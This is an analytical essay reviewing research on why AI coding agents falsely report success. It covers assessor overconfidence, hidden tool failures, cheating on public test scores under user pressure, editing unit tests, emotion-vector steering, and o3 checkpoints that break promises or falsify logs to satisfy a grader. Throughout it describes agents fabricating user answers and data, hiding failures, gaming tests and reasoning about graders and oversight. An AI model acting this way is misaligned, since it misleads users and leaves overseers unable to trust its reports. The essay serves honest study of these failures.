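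This is probably the best evidence for honest error. The assessors hadn't written the code, so they had no failure of their own to hide, yet they believed, or at least stated, that bad work was good. Favoring their own model's work doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own model's changes 23 points higher than other models' changes, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, and every combination of assessor and author was overconfident. If a model can't tell that a change failed even when examining it directly, it seems wrong to call the model dishonest for reporting success.

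One failed attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser shows how this can happen. Before any code was written, an assessor gave the task a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and had no reference to look it up in. An assessor that saw the finished change found the logic sound and gave it 82%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from what made the task hard. Across the three models, estimates made before any work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than later ones did, though the differences are not statistically significant.

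The middle columns are harder to reconcile with the honest-mistake view. An agent that writes a work report has seen the session, so it is more like an assessor who watched the work than one who saw only the result. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's assessors estimated an average chance of success of 17%, below the true rate of 27%. Doubt like that rarely appears in work reports. But the doubt didn't help distinguish success from failure, because estimates for successful and failed sessions stayed close together, and Claude's fell slightly further in the sessions that succeeded. Some of the doubt may also have been a reasonable reaction to seeing unfinished work.

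The errors are mostly overestimates. When the work had failed, 62% of estimates gave it a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% gave it less than a 30% chance when it had succeeded. These errors could still be honest, since honest beliefs are often biased and people are also too optimistic about their own projects. But the view doesn't explain what causes the bias, and training is an obvious candidate.

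*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that coding agents receive so much feedback in training about whether code runs that they learn to treat code that runs as a finished task. An agent trained this way would sincerely believe its mistaken reports of success. The paper describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. The software returned an error when the agent's code had a bad import or an incorrect field name, but gave no warning when the agent chose badly or broke a company policy. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge and wrote working code to follow it.

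### Whether the agent knew

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether the work succeeded, which can be hard to judge. An agent should find it much easier to judge whether it did the work at all. It may not know that its fix fails on some computers, but its own commands show whether it opened a file, so a false claim to have opened one is hard to attribute to missing information.

An agent can have evidence in its context that contradicts its report and still not notice it. Sometimes the contradiction is explicit, as with an error message or a health check that shows the wrong version. In the file reviews, the agent usually has to notice that something is missing, because no tool output lists the files it failed to open. To identify them, it must compare the folder's contents with everything it has read, and it could lose count after several hundred documents.

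Losing count is a poor explanation for the agents that claimed a complete review after reading less than a tenth of the material, though it could reasonably explain missing a few files. An agent doesn't need an exact count to know that it has seen only a small part of a folder. The prompt had also drawn attention to coverage by asking how the agent scoped the review.

If false reports were mainly errors, we might also expect better models to make fewer of them. Smyth and colleagues found that, in both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that had left files unread were about as likely as less capable ones to present the review as complete. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from the accuracy of a model's beliefs, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

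This is evidence against honest error, but it isn't decisive. Smyth and colleagues compared only three models per family, all recent and capable. More capable models may make fewer mistakes but still overlook the same things when they summarize. MASK tested what models say under pressure to lie, while the file reviews involved no such pressure.

A model's reasoning would give more direct evidence, if the harness saves it. Halstead and Westover point out that when a non-reasoning model falsely claims to have completed a task, the cause could be hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception, and the output alone may not show which. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, tasks it couldn't do, such as working through a program's steps exactly as written and reporting the result. They frequently found what they describe as intentional deception in its reasoning. Honest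 mistakes can't explain these cases, but o3-mini is an old model, and the researchers chose a type of request that often brought out the behaviour.

In ordinary coding sessions, clear proof that the agent knew it was overselling is rare. Transluce counted such proof as one of its grounds for calling overselling severe, and only about one in twenty of the SWE-chat sessions with overselling were severe on any grounds. The lack of proof doesn't establish that the agent was ignorant, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer.

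The worst reports don't always have the most incriminating reasoning, either. In the severe case described earlier, an agent invented a user's answers to sixteen design questions. Each time the agent asked a question, a broken tool returned the same message that the user had answered, with no answer included. The agent then named a specific choice in its reasoning, such as "The user selected 'Keep both versions'". When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent wrote, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself."

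Transluce rejects honest error as an explanation here because an agent can only be mistaken about something it had some basis to believe, and an empty reply gave it no basis for any particular answer. That seems right, but the agent's reasoning doesn't show that it knew the answers were missing and decided to hide it. The agent invented the answers in its reasoning before it reported them, so it seems to have misled itself as well as the user, or at least to have written as if it had. The broken tool may have contributed by reporting that there was an answer. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person fills a gap in memory with an invented account and believes it. That word fits this case better than "lie" or "mistake". Greenblatt uses it too, and suspects that the overselling he saw comes largely from motivated reasoning and confabulation, with little active planning to mislead.

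Greenblatt's agents sometimes disclose what they skipped, but in a place where the reader may miss it. A report's limitations section might mention an untested part without making it clear that the agent didn't do that part. The agent must have registered the gap in some sense to write that sentence. Errors of memory can't explain reports like these, because they include the fact but give it too little emphasis.

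Apparent confusion is also easy to interpret too charitably. The discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a post about how to tell a confused model from a misaligned one, includes a warning that reasoning models may increasingly get away with motivated reasoning and with seeming confused. If developers punish obvious lies more than apparent mistakes, training could favour false reports that look like mistakes.

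### What an admission proves

One simple test is to ask the agent. Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically told him at once that it hadn't. It had presumably not reopened the files or run anything again, so it looks as though the agent already had the answer and left it out of the report. Greenblatt says only that this implies the AI might have known "at some level", and he is unsure whether the knowledge was available to the character that the model presents to users.

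Defenders of the honest-mistake view have two replies. The first is that the question prompts the agent to look again at the original request. When an agent writes its closing message, the most recent text in its prompt is usually about the last thing it did, and it may just describe that. When asked about the full instructions, it can go back to them and compare them with what it did. Similarly, people asked whether they attached the file to an email know the answer immediately, even though they weren't concealing it before.

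The other reply is that the agent may confess because it has been accused. People rarely ask whether someone finished the whole job unless they doubt it, and agreeing with a user's suspicion is a form of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that every model they tested beyond the base stage sometimes gave in when a user objected. An agent that does this would sometimes admit to failures that never happened, so its admission would be weak evidence about what it had known.

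Yang and colleagues' collection doesn't entirely rule this out. They started with 395 disputed claims, and in every case the agent had conceded that it was wrong. For 56 of these, about one in seven, the records didn't show the state of the work clearly enough to identify the error. Some of those concessions may be correct, but the agent may have been responding partly to the objection.

Kaddour and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish between the two replies. In one version, they told the models assessing the work to look for bugs before estimating its chance of success. If this instruction makes the models check more carefully, their estimates should fall mainly for work that failed, but if it just leads them to agree that something must be wrong, the estimates should fall about equally for good and bad work.

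| Model | Fall in estimate when the work had failed | Fall when it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for successful and failed work alike. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for failed work, as expected if they were really re-examining it, though neither difference is statistically significant with so few tasks. One failed change was supposed to make a library catalogue's search return an extra identifier. The ordinary assessor saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The assessor looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

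So asking a model a question can lead it to learn something new, but it can also make the model express doubt without having learned anything. But Kaddour and colleagues' assessors were judging whether code worked, while Greenblatt was asking whether the agent had done what he asked, which an agent should need much less investigation to answer. His observation is still fairly strong evidence that the information was easy to reach, but weaker evidence that the agent was thinking of it when it wrote the report.

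A better test would ask agents the same neutral question after complete and incomplete work. An agent that answers "no" both times is giving in to the user, while one that answers correctly both times had access to the facts. Researchers could also vary when they ask, since an honest mistake is a much weaker explanation if the agent gives the right answer just before writing a false report than if it does so later. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to volunteer such admissions, but their confessions don't show how they would have answered without that training.

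### Evidence from inside the model

Because a model's statements about itself are unreliable, researchers have also looked at its internal activity. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Each time a model chose an action, they recorded the numbers in its final layer. They averaged these recordings over the session, excluding the final step, when the model submitted its answer. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the average whether the model would complete the task.

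With the largest model on the database tasks, the probe ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. The figure was 62% for predictions based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and 74% for a more elaborate method that tracked how those probabilities changed during the session. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best predictions came from the model's internal activity, using either this probe or a second method that measured how the activity changed from step to step.

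The results support only a limited yes to the title's question of whether agents know when they succeed. They show that a model's internal states contain information about success that its output probabilities don't reveal. If larger agents are similar, they may report success even when their internal states contain usable signs of failure. But the researchers trained the probe on the correct outcomes, and the model had no such help in interpreting its own states. The probe might also be detecting that a task is difficult rather than that this attempt has failed. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people use for serious work, and none of them wrote a report that the researchers could compare with its internal state.

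Evidence from a frontier model is more suggestive but anecdotal. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos including exploit attempts* reports that Anthropic, using interpretability techniques, found a case where the model ignored an instruction not to use macros and added a variable suggesting that it had complied.

To find out whether agents represent their own reports as false, researchers would need to read a model's internal state while it writes a claim such as "I reviewed every file". They could train a probe on statements that the model clearly knows to be true or false, then apply it to accurate and inaccurate work reports. If the probe scored the inaccurate claims like known falsehoods, it would be hard to argue that those claims were honest mistakes. If it scored them like the accurate claims, the model probably believed them, unless a probe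 trained on simple statements doesn't work on an agent's account of a long session.

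## The view that agents avoid admitting failure under pressure

The fourth explanation is that agents have learned to avoid giving bad news, and that pressure, such as a demanding user or a run of failures, triggers this habit. The approval and grader views explain why good news might be rewarded in general. If this view is also right, agents should misreport the same kind of failure more often when the pressure is higher. A proper test would vary only the pressure and check the agent's report. Each experiment so far does part of this.

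### Bad news among people

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". They wanted to know whether people hold back news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an expected punishment or the messenger's own connection to the news. An agent reporting its own failed work is in a worse position than the messengers in that experiment, because it is also responsible for the bad news.

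Later experiments confirmed the effect but support different explanations for it. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), researchers timed how long 330 women, working in pairs, took to give good or bad news. The effect appeared with both friends and strangers, and the results fitted the idea that messengers worry about how they come across. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* compared how 309 people delivered good and bad news face to face, by text message and by email. People were more reluctant to deliver bad news whatever the channel, and the results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

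Reluctance to speak is closer to an omission than to an overclaim, but people in organizations sometimes go further and hide problems from their superiors to protect their image or avoid punishment. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that management researchers have long studied this behavior.

Models learn from a great deal of text by and about people who avoid admitting failure under pressure. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) argues that predicting this text well probably requires a model to represent emotional states, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to play an assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.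 If so, an agent in trouble could write the report that a worried junior employee would write, even if no grader had ever rewarded such a report. But the same text also includes candid bug reports and accounts of why projects failed, so we can't tell from pretraining alone which kind of employee the model will imitate.

### What counts as pressure

In this view, pressure can mean the wording of a request or the state of the task, such as a broken tool or a fourth failed test. It can also mean a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can measure and change. The view doesn't require the model to feel anything.

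Wording is the easiest of these to vary, but its effects are the hardest to interpret. A user who keeps insisting on a higher score is also telling the agent what matters to them, so an agent that then cuts corners may be following what it takes to be the user's priorities. To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers have to change the tone without changing what the user seems to want.

### Failures that agents hid

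Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agent could not complete as requested. The obstacles were of five types, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Average share of tasks in which the agent hid the problem |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | 62.5% |
| The file opened but lacked the needed information | 76.4% |
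| The file wouldn't open, but a similarly named decoy would | 53.6% |
| The agent had to download a document but had no download tool | 72.1% |
| The agent had to download a document that didn't exist | 60.7% |

In the decoy tasks, the figure covers only agents that both hid the problem and used the decoy's contents. When the document didn't exist, agents passed off an invented file as the requested one in 45% of tasks.

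Some logs are hard to explain as honest mistakes. One agent searched for a drug's dose and recorded "Dose found: None", then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

This view is meant to explain misleading reports like these. But Guo and colleagues had removed explicit pressure from the instructions and didn't run a version with it for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that agents often hide failures without explicit pressure, but not whether such pressure makes them do it more.

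The researchers varied other parts of the instructions for three of the models. The table shows how often each model hid the problem before and after the change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Ask only for the download, with no second task | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
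| Tell the agent not to guess and to report anomalies | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

A required format might be a choice from several options or a Python dictionary. Guo and colleagues suggest that this implicitly pressures the agent to favour the format over honesty. A simpler explanation is that an agent told to reply with one option and nothing else has nowhere to mention a broken tool. But this can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents still hid the problem in about half to three quarters of the tasks when they could answer freely.

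Guo and colleagues' own explanation doesn't depend on pressure. They suspect that training favours answers that look complete, and that agents treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch because it is only a short line of text with no instructions on what to do next.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much the error message affects whether a model answers honestly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made the tool fail in eight ways. When the tool returned an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers in 172 attempts under a typical set of instructions. When the tool returned "ok" but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest.

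The avoidance view does not easily explain this. The model reliably reported failure when the tool returned an explicit error, and went wrong when it had to notice the failure itself. An agent that avoids bad news should have trouble reporting explicit errors, because they are the clearest bad news. The pattern looks more like honest mistakes, especially as some of the "dishonest" answers just repeated a garbled value as though it were the real one.

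However, the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tasks also returned error messages, and agents often hid those failures anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, did so in half of the tasks with a broken file reader. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues' agents could often produce a plausible answer by guessing between options or searching the web. The balance of a fictional account is much harder to guess, so the model was less able to give a plausible answer instead of admitting failure.

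### Pressing an agent for a better result

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents machine-learning projects and varied conditions including the tone of the user's messages. They scored the results on a public data set, whose answers were in the agent's workspace, and a private set, which was hidden. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its public score and asked for a better one. The agent could improve its method, or cheat by copying the public answers or training on them. Agents cheated in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30% (the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462).

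The researchers then tried four levels of pressure with four models on three of the tasks, which makes 12 runs per level.

| Pressure | Example of the user's messages | Runs with cheating by round 5 | Average round of first cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
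| Very high | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

The first three rows fit the avoidance view, but the fourth doesn't, since agents cheated later when the user was openly hostile than when the user was merely insistent. With only 12 runs at each level, this reversal could be chance. The gentle user not only had a softer tone but also asked for a "clean" improvement, which is a hint not to cheat.

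Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating even when the user stayed just as demanding. Agents cheated in all 12 runs under the usual high-pressure messages. They cheated in 9 when the instructions added that the public answers belonged to a held-out test, and in only 1 when the instructions forbade using those answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the shortcut, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. This suggests that much of the cheating depended on what the agents thought the user would allow.

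Agents also needed little pressure to cheat. In a simpler pilot study, GPT-5.4 first cheated after an average of 1.4 rounds, so in most runs it must have cheated before the user asked for any improvement. More capable models cheated more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. This may be evidence against repeated failure being the main trigger, since weaker models fail more, but they may have cheated less because they were worse at spotting the shortcut.

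Chen and colleagues measured cheating, not whether agents told the user how they had raised the score. But the score can mislead a user even if the agent says nothing false. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the hidden data. A user who looked only at the public score would have thought the job was finished.

Bu and colleagues' SPADE-Bench (2026) also puts agents under pressure, in an environment with simulated tools. According to Smyth and colleagues, it scores the difference between the plan an agent declares and the tool calls it then makes. This difference does not necessarily involve cheating or a false report, because an agent may have good reasons to change its plan and may tell the user that it did.

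*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested how the tone of a follow-up message affected a model's next answer. The main experiment used a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and four impossible coding tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. After a first attempt, the model received its test results with one of eight follow-up messages. Its final answer acknowledged the impossibility in 7 of 20 runs after a calm message and in none of 20 after a "pressure" message. Shortcut language appeared in 11 of the pressure runs and none of the calm ones. In a separate experiment, a slightly larger model showed a similar drop, from 15 acknowledgements in 20 runs to 2.

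The wording of the messages weakens this evidence. The "pressure" message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, which is permission as much as pressure. The calm message said that the constraint couldn't be satisfied in the general case and asked for the most truthful answer. Usman also scored the answers by keyword, counting phrases such as "cannot" and "general case" as honest and "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests" as signs of cheating. All of these phrases appear in the corresponding messages, so a model that just echoed the user would have produced much the same result. An answer that openly admitted to hardcoding the visible tests would also have counted as cheating, even though it was honest.

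The messages that applied pressure without offering a shortcut are more informative. The model acknowledged that the task was impossible in 2 of 20 runs after a message shaming it for its first failure, and in none of 20 after a message saying that senior leadership was watching. After an encouraging message that praised honesty, it did so in 4 of 20. The direction of these differences fits the avoidance view, but the differences are small and there was no neutral message for comparison.

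### Desperation inside a model

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by changing the model's internal activity instead of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. They could then measure how strongly the pattern was present while the model worked, or add it to the model's activity, which is called steering.

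Anthropic's summary of the research describes coding tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one example, the "desperate" vector grew stronger each time the model failed, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

This comparison is the best evidence that something like pressure can cause misconduct, because it doesn't depend on a user hinting at what is allowed. Steering towards desperation sometimes produced cheating with reasoning that read as calm and methodical, so a calm transcript doesn't rule out pressure as the cause.

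In another example, the "desperate" vector activated far into a coding session, when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. This fits Greenblatt's remark that the early stopping he saw looks like desperation. But one example doesn't show that the vector causes agents to stop early.

Calling the vector "desperate" may overstate what it represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that this method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually go with it. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people who have run out of options, so the vector might represent having no legitimate options left. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves stress that their results don't imply the model has any subjective experience.

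Whether the vector represents an emotion or a dead end doesn't matter much for explaining misconduct, because either way a failing task activates something that makes cheating more likely. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Soothing words might help if the vector represents an emotion, but if it represents a dead end, it would make more sense to give the agent a legitimate way out, such as permission to report failure.

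A bigger gap is that the coding experiment measured whether the model cheated, not what it told the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors influence sycophancy, which is closer to giving false good news. But they found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing. In Anthropic's example, the "desperate" vector had already subsided when the cheat worked, and an agent normally writes its report after that. Desperation may therefore be a better explanation for why an agent cheats than for why it later fails to mention the cheating.

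### Misreporting without pressure

Agents can over-report success even without pressure. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts in OverclaimBench, and most of the incomplete runs were still misleading. In a study by Guo and colleagues, agents hid failures from users who had made ordinary requests.

The "desperate" vector responded to failed tests even when no user scolded the agent, which gives some support to the reply that an unfinished task is itself a source of pressure. But if every unfinished task counts as pressure, we can no longer use the avoidance view to predict when agents will misreport more. All that remains is the claim that agents tend not to admit failure, which the approval and grader views already explain.

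These results still allow a more modest view, that training may give agents a tendency to misreport and that pressure may strengthen it. Chen and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this view for cheating, since some agents cheated even with the gentlest user, but most cheated sooner when the user was more insistent.

The motive is harder to establish. An agent that has learned to always produce an answer and an agent that has learned to avoid blame will both guess when a tool breaks, and their reports may be identical. Researchers could tell them apart by giving agents the same half-finished job and the same request for a summary, after the user has been either patient or angry about earlier failures. The agent that always answers should write the same summary in both cases, while the agent that avoids blame should hide more from the angry user.

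### Making failure easier to report

If agents avoid admitting failure, asking them to report it should make their answers more honest. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. The status it gave was accurate more than 99% of the time, so the model could nearly always identify a failure when required to.

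Sethi and colleagues found that none of the instructions supplied with nine agent frameworks specified what a model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of these sets of instructions, and the one that most firmly demanded a final answer, CrewAI's, had the highest rate of dishonest answers, 24.67%. This fits the view that demanding results discourages models from admitting failure, but the researchers tested CrewAI's instructions under a different procedure, so the rate isn't directly comparable with most of the others.

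Less specific requests to disclose problems have helped less. Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the three models still hid the problem in 25% to 50% of tasks. In OverclaimBench, most agents that left files unread didn't say so, although the prompt included a question about scope. An agent can answer such a question at length without mentioning what it skipped, whereas a required status line forces it to either admit the failure or make a false claim. Classifying one tool result is also much easier than keeping track of a whole folder.

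The status line's success doesn't show that agents had been avoiding bad news. The line makes failure an acceptable answer, which should help an agent that avoids admitting it. But it also makes the model check the result before answering, which should help an agent that would otherwise have made an honest mistake. Sethi and colleagues attribute the success to the instruction naming a failure state that the model can choose instead of answering.

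There is much less evidence about removing deadlines and blame. Chen and colleagues found less early cheating when the user was gentler, but they didn't examine reports. Usman examined the model's answers, but the calm message in that study also said that the task was impossible. Asking a coding agent for an explicit status on each part of the job currently has better support as a way to get accurate reports than asking gently.

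## Whose approval the agent tracks

If agents learned to over-report from human approval, their reports should be tuned to what the reader hopes to hear, whereas if they learned it from graders, the reports should be tuned to whatever scores the work. A single report rarely shows whether the approval view or the grader view is right, because finished work both pleases users and scores well with graders. To tell the two views apart, researchers need cases in which different things would satisfy the user, the developer and the grader.

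Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. The grader can be a scorer in training or in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and treat it as a matter of degree.

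### Teaching a model what its grader wants

To test whose approval an agent tracks, researchers can state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one such trial, a model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the user's way. Such responses don't show whether the model acts to serve users or to look as if it does.

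Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 blog posts, memos, news articles and other documents from a fictional world in which that authority prefers a certain way of writing Python code. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these documents, much as in pretraining, and then gave it ordinary coding tasks without showing it the documents again. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the authority's preference, because the model could then have imitated those responses.

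There were four authorities: the automated grader that scores code in OpenAI's training, the developers who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. The last was a control, since it has little to do with a model's situation. The preferences concerned three matters of style:

- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop
- single or double quotation marks
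- catching errors or stopping as soon as something goes wrong

The researchers picked these because neither option is correct, which leaves a model little reason to switch except that somebody prefers it.

### Why one authority is not enough

Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be pursuing the reward, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference "belief transfer", and it spoiled their early experiments. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted comprehensions.

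Their solution was to set two authorities against each other and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D, such as the user, prefers the opposite, ¬f. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of a copy's answers that contain f, the log-odds gap is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

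where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority, and a negative gap means the reverse. A gap near zero could mean that the two have equal influence or that the model ignores both.

The researchers use log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% can get only slightly closer to that limit. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four points, but it multiplies the odds by about five, the same as a rise from 50% to 84%. They add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each count, which avoids infinite values when a feature appears in every answer or in none.

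### Checking the method on models with a known target

A flawed method might indicate that a model aims to please the grader even when it doesn't. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one authority in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the sessions where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those sessions so that pleasing that authority looked like its own aim, and fine-tuned it on the edited sessions.

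On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. On three further sets of tasks, it also did so for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over the user.

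The researchers blame this version of the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and earlier versions had often reverted to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The training to please users had also worked less well than the other two kinds. Compared with the original model, the gaps had at least moved towards the user.

This is a reasonable defence, but it limits what a single measurement can show. A model trained to please users still produced gaps in favour of the grader, so such a gap doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to users. Changes between versions of the same model are more trustworthy evidence.

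The method also detected a difference that Højmark and colleagues had not trained into the models. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On comprehensions in short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another downloadable model, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

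### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

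From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the average gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities (users, leadership and EU law) grew, while the gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This helps rule out that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, which should have widened the other gaps too.

The trend was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about a broken promise, but weaker on two other sets of tasks. One set mixed coding with a moral dilemma. In the other, an agent solved programming exercises in a realistic working environment, and for some pairs of authorities the change was uncertain or slightly negative. This second set is probably the closest to what people use coding agents for, so its weaker trend matters. Højmark and colleagues don't know the reason. These tasks may provoke less reward-seeking,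 or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them.

The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, but the remaining differences could also have affected the results. One grader document, a screencast script, includes the claim that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of quality checks. In one document about OpenAI's leadership, a staff meeting transcript, double quotation marks are called "a commitment". A model might act on a pass rate more readily than on a slogan, whichever authority it came from. Højmark and colleagues argue that such differences can't explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents, but they could if later checkpoints react to them more strongly.

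It is also unclear how strongly models hold beliefs learned from synthetic documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on such documents does not protect models against the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause. The beliefs in the o3 experiment were at least strong enough to change the code the models wrote, but the tasks were mostly short, and all checkpoints came from a single training run.

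### Breaking a promise for the grader

To test whether the grader's influence extends to honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote some documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others in which the roles are reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task in which the agent has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but can't complete the work without breaking that promise.

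| o3 checkpoint | Broken promises when the documents say the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when they say it rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. For the late checkpoint, ln(0.87/0.13) is about 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) is about −2.31, so the gap in log-odds is about 4.2. Switching from the honesty documents to the completion documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and by about 2 for the early one.

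The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any documents, so that figure does not by itself show that the documents taught it to value completion. It may already have been acting as though completion was what counted. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. But both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it had before reading them, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made all the copies somewhat more honest. If so, that shift may have hidden an effect of the completion documents.

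The 9% also shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what the grader favoured. In those documents, the model usually kept its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished.

In one hand-picked session, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest answer, reasoned that the tests would fail, and made a promise that it went on to break. It didn't tell the user it had broken the promise, which would count as an omission in a work report.

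The documents also had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one in a task where an agent faces penalties unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory log. A false log is closer to a false work report than a broken promise is, because the log and the report both misstate what happened. But neither task involved an ordinary summary at the end of a coding session, where nobody has demanded a promise or threatened a penalty. Both also set the grader against the developer, so they don't show whether the model would have sided with a user who wanted the truth.

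### Models that reason about graders

The o3 checkpoints also wrote about graders in their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, both in alignment tests and on hard engineering problems. In at least one test, it increased while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

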